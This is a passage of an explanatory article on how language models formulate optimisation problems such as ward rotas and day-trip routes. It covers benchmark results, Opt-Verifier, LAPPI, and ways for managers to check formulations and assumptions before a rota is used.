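The solutions that satisfied every constraint were usually good, with average values between 89 and 96 per cent of the optimum. The models' main difficulty was satisfying all the constraints at once, even though the description included every one. They satisfied them all 71 per cent of the time on average in shift scheduling, but only once in 120 attempts in crew assignment, where limits on workload, coverage and qualifications interact.

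These results date from February 2026, and newer models may well do better. But formulation is still difficult for newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, working alone in the tests of TACIT, repaired faulty formulations in fewer than half of its runs.

ConstraintBench's checking program may be more useful to a ward than the benchmark's scores. Once the manager has approved a list of rules, a short program can test any rota against them, whoever or whatever produced it.

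### Can general knowledge fill the gaps?

A language model has learned from a great deal of text about rotas, routes and factories, so it might supply some of what a user leaves out. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs, where each connection has a maximum capacity. The description doesn't mention that water leaving an intermediate reservoir must first have entered it. GPT-4o-mini left this rule out, so its formulation allowed water to appear from nothing. When the researchers had it name the type of problem first, it identified a "maximum flow problem" and included the rule.

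Before writing any formulas, the language model in Opt-Verifier names the standard type of problem, then the closest variant, then the constraints that usually come with it and any special requirements in the description. Other steps check the result. The table compares Opt-Verifier with simply asking GPT-4o-mini for a formulation.

| Collection of problems | Simple request | Opt-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
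| NL4Opt | 64.6% | 96.5% |
| ComplexOR | 31.5% | 78.9% |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 27.9% | 66.7% |
| IndustryOR | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| OptMATH | 15.6% | 34.3% |

Naming the problem type accounts for part of the gain. Without that step, accuracy fell from 45 to 34 per cent on IndustryOR and from 78.9 to 63.1 per cent on ComplexOR. ComplexOR has only 19 problems, however, so the drop there is a difference of three problems.

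GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model by 2026 standards. GPT-5.1 scored 65 per cent on IndustryOR without any of these steps, well above Opt-Verifier's 45, although the two papers may have used different versions of the collection. The published answers also contain errors. When Liu and colleagues repeated their tests on corrected versions, Opt-Verifier's score fell to 86 per cent on NL4Opt and rose to 52.3 on IndustryOR.

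A language model's general knowledge works best for conventional rules, which hold for nearly everyone with a given type of problem, such as that a nurse cannot work on two wards at once or that a lorry cannot carry more than its capacity. Even conventional rules can be wrong in a particular place. The textbook rule sets the water entering a reservoir equal to the water leaving it, but reservoirs store water, so the two amounts may differ over a single day.

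A language model may infer from its training data that most wards limit night shifts, but it cannot infer local facts, such as whether a particular ward allows three or four. Nor can it infer that Ben, a nurse on that ward, has an evening class on Thursdays. It may find the class in the staff calendar if it has access, but that information comes from the calendar rather than from its training data.

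Contested priorities are even harder, because any value the model supplies would be a guess at something nobody has decided. Suppose it adds a penalty of 25 euros for each extra night the busiest nurse works compared with the least busy, because similar formulations often include one. The amount may be typical, but neither the manager nor the nurses have agreed to it.

The benchmarks can't measure how well a language model handles such priorities. They need a reference answer to mark against, so their problems come with the priorities already settled.

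### Asking or assuming

A human modeller who noticed that the manager had not mentioned leave would probably ask about it. A language model has no reason to do the same in the tests described here. ConstraintBench requires a complete solution in a single reply and counts any reply its program can't read as a failure, so a model that answered with a question would score zero. This is fair for ConstraintBench, whose descriptions are complete, but a developer who trained a model to do well on such tests would be rewarding it for making assumptions instead of asking.

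Researchers could test directly whether a model asks about missing rules by taking complete problem descriptions and deleting one rule from each. A person, or a program simulating one, would have the deleted rule but reveal it only when asked. The researchers could then count how often the model asks about the rule and how often it makes an assumption without saying so. They should also count needless questions, since a model could find every missing rule by asking about everything, and a manager would soon stop reading so many questions.

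The solver can help choose the questions. If the language model is unsure about a rule, it can have the solver find the best rota under each possible answer. The model then asks about the rule only if the rotas differ. In the table, every question after the first assumes a three-night limit.

| Possible question | What depends on the answer | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|
| May a nurse work three nights or four? | 3-3-1 for 1,520 euros, or 4-3-0 for 1,460 | Yes |
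| Is Ana away this week? | 3-3-1, or no feasible rota | Yes |
| Is it worth 40 euros to narrow the gap by a night? | 3-3-1, or 3-2-2 for 1,560 euros | Yes |
| Does Cleo refuse to work more than two nights? | 3-3-1 either way | Not this week |

General knowledge seems most useful here. A language model that has read about many hospital rotas can suggest that leave, rest and qualifications usually matter, and the manager can say what her ward requires. Answering three or four well-chosen questions would take her far less time than answering the hundreds that constraint acquisition may need. But the model's suggestions may leave out a rule peculiar to her ward.

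### Planning a day trip by conversation

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, built a system that keeps the user in the conversation. They tried it on planning a day's sightseeing. The traveller describes what she likes, GPT-4 suggests places, and she picks the ones that interest her. GPT-4 then gives each place a score from 0 to 10 according to her stated preferences and estimates how long she will want to stay. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and she enters the total time she has. A commercial solver called Gurobi then solves this problem:

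```
maximise     (total score of the places visited) − 0.1 × (total time)
subject to   walking time + visiting time ≤ the traveller's limit
             one continuous route that starts and ends at the station
```

If the traveller dislikes the route, she can add places or describe her preferences differently, and the solver runs again. The system gets walking times from a map and the time limit from the traveller, and uses the language model to turn vague wishes into numbers.

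Twelve people tested LAPPI. Each planned trips in three cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes per city. They used one version of LAPPI with a single language model, another in which two language models made suggestions, and a set of ordinary tools: Google Maps, Google Search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet that added up the times. The order of these three setups varied from person to person.

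Participants found both versions of LAPPI more efficient and easier than the ordinary tools. They were more confident in their plans and thought the routes made better sense given where they had to start and finish. Their ratings of how well the finished plans reflected their preferences did not differ significantly, but these ratings were high with every tool, and a study of only 12 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants noticed no difference from the second language model.

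Four of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools exceeded the ten-hour maximum, even though the spreadsheet displayed the total. None of LAPPI's 24 plans did, because the limit was a hard constraint. However, the visiting times were GPT-4's estimates. If GPT-4 allows an hour for a museum and the traveller stays for two, a plan calculated to fit within ten hours could take longer.

Kuroki and colleagues also gave the 24 finished problems to GPT-4 to solve without Gurobi. GPT-4 kept to the time limit in 23, but its routes included about three places on average, compared with between four and five for LAPPI. This comparison is fair because both had the same scores and visiting times.

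The system can change the places, scores and times in the problem, but not the kinds of constraint. A traveller who wants an early lunch needs a constraint on when she reaches a restaurant, and someone who is worried about money needs a budget, but the formulation has neither. Kuroki and colleagues suggest letting the language model write such constraints, which would make the system more flexible but also expose it to the errors that OPT-Engine found. One participant also wanted to know why the route left out certain places. Running the solver with one of those places forced into the route could show what would have to be removed.

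### Access for people without a modeller

Few people can use a solver today. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which 81 per cent of Gurobi's users held advanced degrees, and nearly half specialised in operations research. A small ward is unlikely to employ anyone like that. If its manager can't describe her problem to a language model, she will probably draw up the rota by hand, which has faults of its own, as the four overlong sightseeing plans suggest. Comparing an automated formulation only with an expert's would therefore be unfair.

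Practising modellers worry that people without training will accept wrong formulations, a concern that also came up in the interviews by Lawless and colleagues. The LAPPI study gives this worry some support. Participants became more confident in their plans but did not clearly feel that the plans suited them better. Some of that confidence was justified, because the solver found efficient routes. But a well-drawn map and precise timetable could also make a plan look more reliable than it is, because the visiting times are only estimates.

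The risk also depends on who has to live with the result. A tourist with a bad plan can skip a museum and lose little. Ana has to work the night shifts she is assigned, and she never saw the description used to produce them. A system good enough for planning a trip could still be unfit for scheduling a ward unless somebody checks the formulation as well as the rota.

### Checks before anyone uses the rota

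One way to check a formulation is to translate it back into ordinary language. In Opt-Verifier, one copy of the language model summarises the finished formulation, and another compares this summary with the requirements drawn from the problem description. SAC-Opt does this for each constraint separately and rewrites only those that don't match. Zhang and colleagues report that SAC-Opt raised accuracy by 7.7 per cent on average across seven collections of problems.

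If the ward's code limited nights in a row, the translation would be "Nobody works more than three nights in a row", and the manager could see at once that this isn't what she meant. She should read the translation herself, because the automatic comparison misses many errors. On real mistakes by language models, Opt-Verifier's comparison caught 89 per cent of errors in the objective but only 67 per cent of errors in the constraints. About a quarter of its warnings about constraints were false alarms.

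Opt-Verifier also describes the solution in words and checks it for absurdities. In one example, it detected that two closed warehouses were still supplying customers, because the formulation had no constraint linking supply to whether a warehouse was open. This second check caught 79 per cent of constraint errors. Using both checks should catch more errors than either alone, but perhaps not many more, because the same language model runs both and may misread the same sentence twice.

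The manager can also test a formulation with rotas she already knows are acceptable or unacceptable. The software fixes all 21 variables to match a test rota, and the solver checks whether the result is feasible. In this example, the first two rotas should fail and the third should pass.

| Rule in the code | Ana works all seven nights | Ana works every night but Thursday, Ben works Thursday | Ana Mon–Wed, Ben Thu–Sat, Cleo Sun |
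|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts |
| At most three nights in a row | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts |
| No two nights in a row | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects (wrong) |
| At most three nights in total | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Only the middle rota distinguishes a limit on consecutive nights from a limit on total nights, and only the last rota exposes a rule that is too strict. A language model could propose such borderline cases, but the manager has to judge them, because if the same model wrote the code and marked the tests, one misreading could make both wrong. The manager can keep the tests and rerun them whenever somebody changes the formulation.

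Neither check will find a rule that the manager never thought of. To help find such rules, the software can list the formulation's assumptions, including those made by leaving something out.

| Assumption | Where it came from | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse a night is enough | The manager's description | The manager |
| The limit of three nights applies to the whole week | The language model's reading of her words | The manager |
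| All three nurses are free every night | Nobody mentioned leave | Ana, Ben and Cleo |
| Nobody has a day shift straight after a night | The formulation has no day shifts | Whoever draws up the day rota |
| Sharing the nights more evenly is worth nothing | The objective contains only cost | The manager, after hearing from the nurses |

People tend to approve long lists of assumptions without reading them, so the software could first show the assumptions that would change the rota if they were false, and leave the rest for anyone who wants them. It should also send each assumption to the person who can confirm it. The manager can quickly approve the line about leave, but only Ben can add that he has a class on Thursday.
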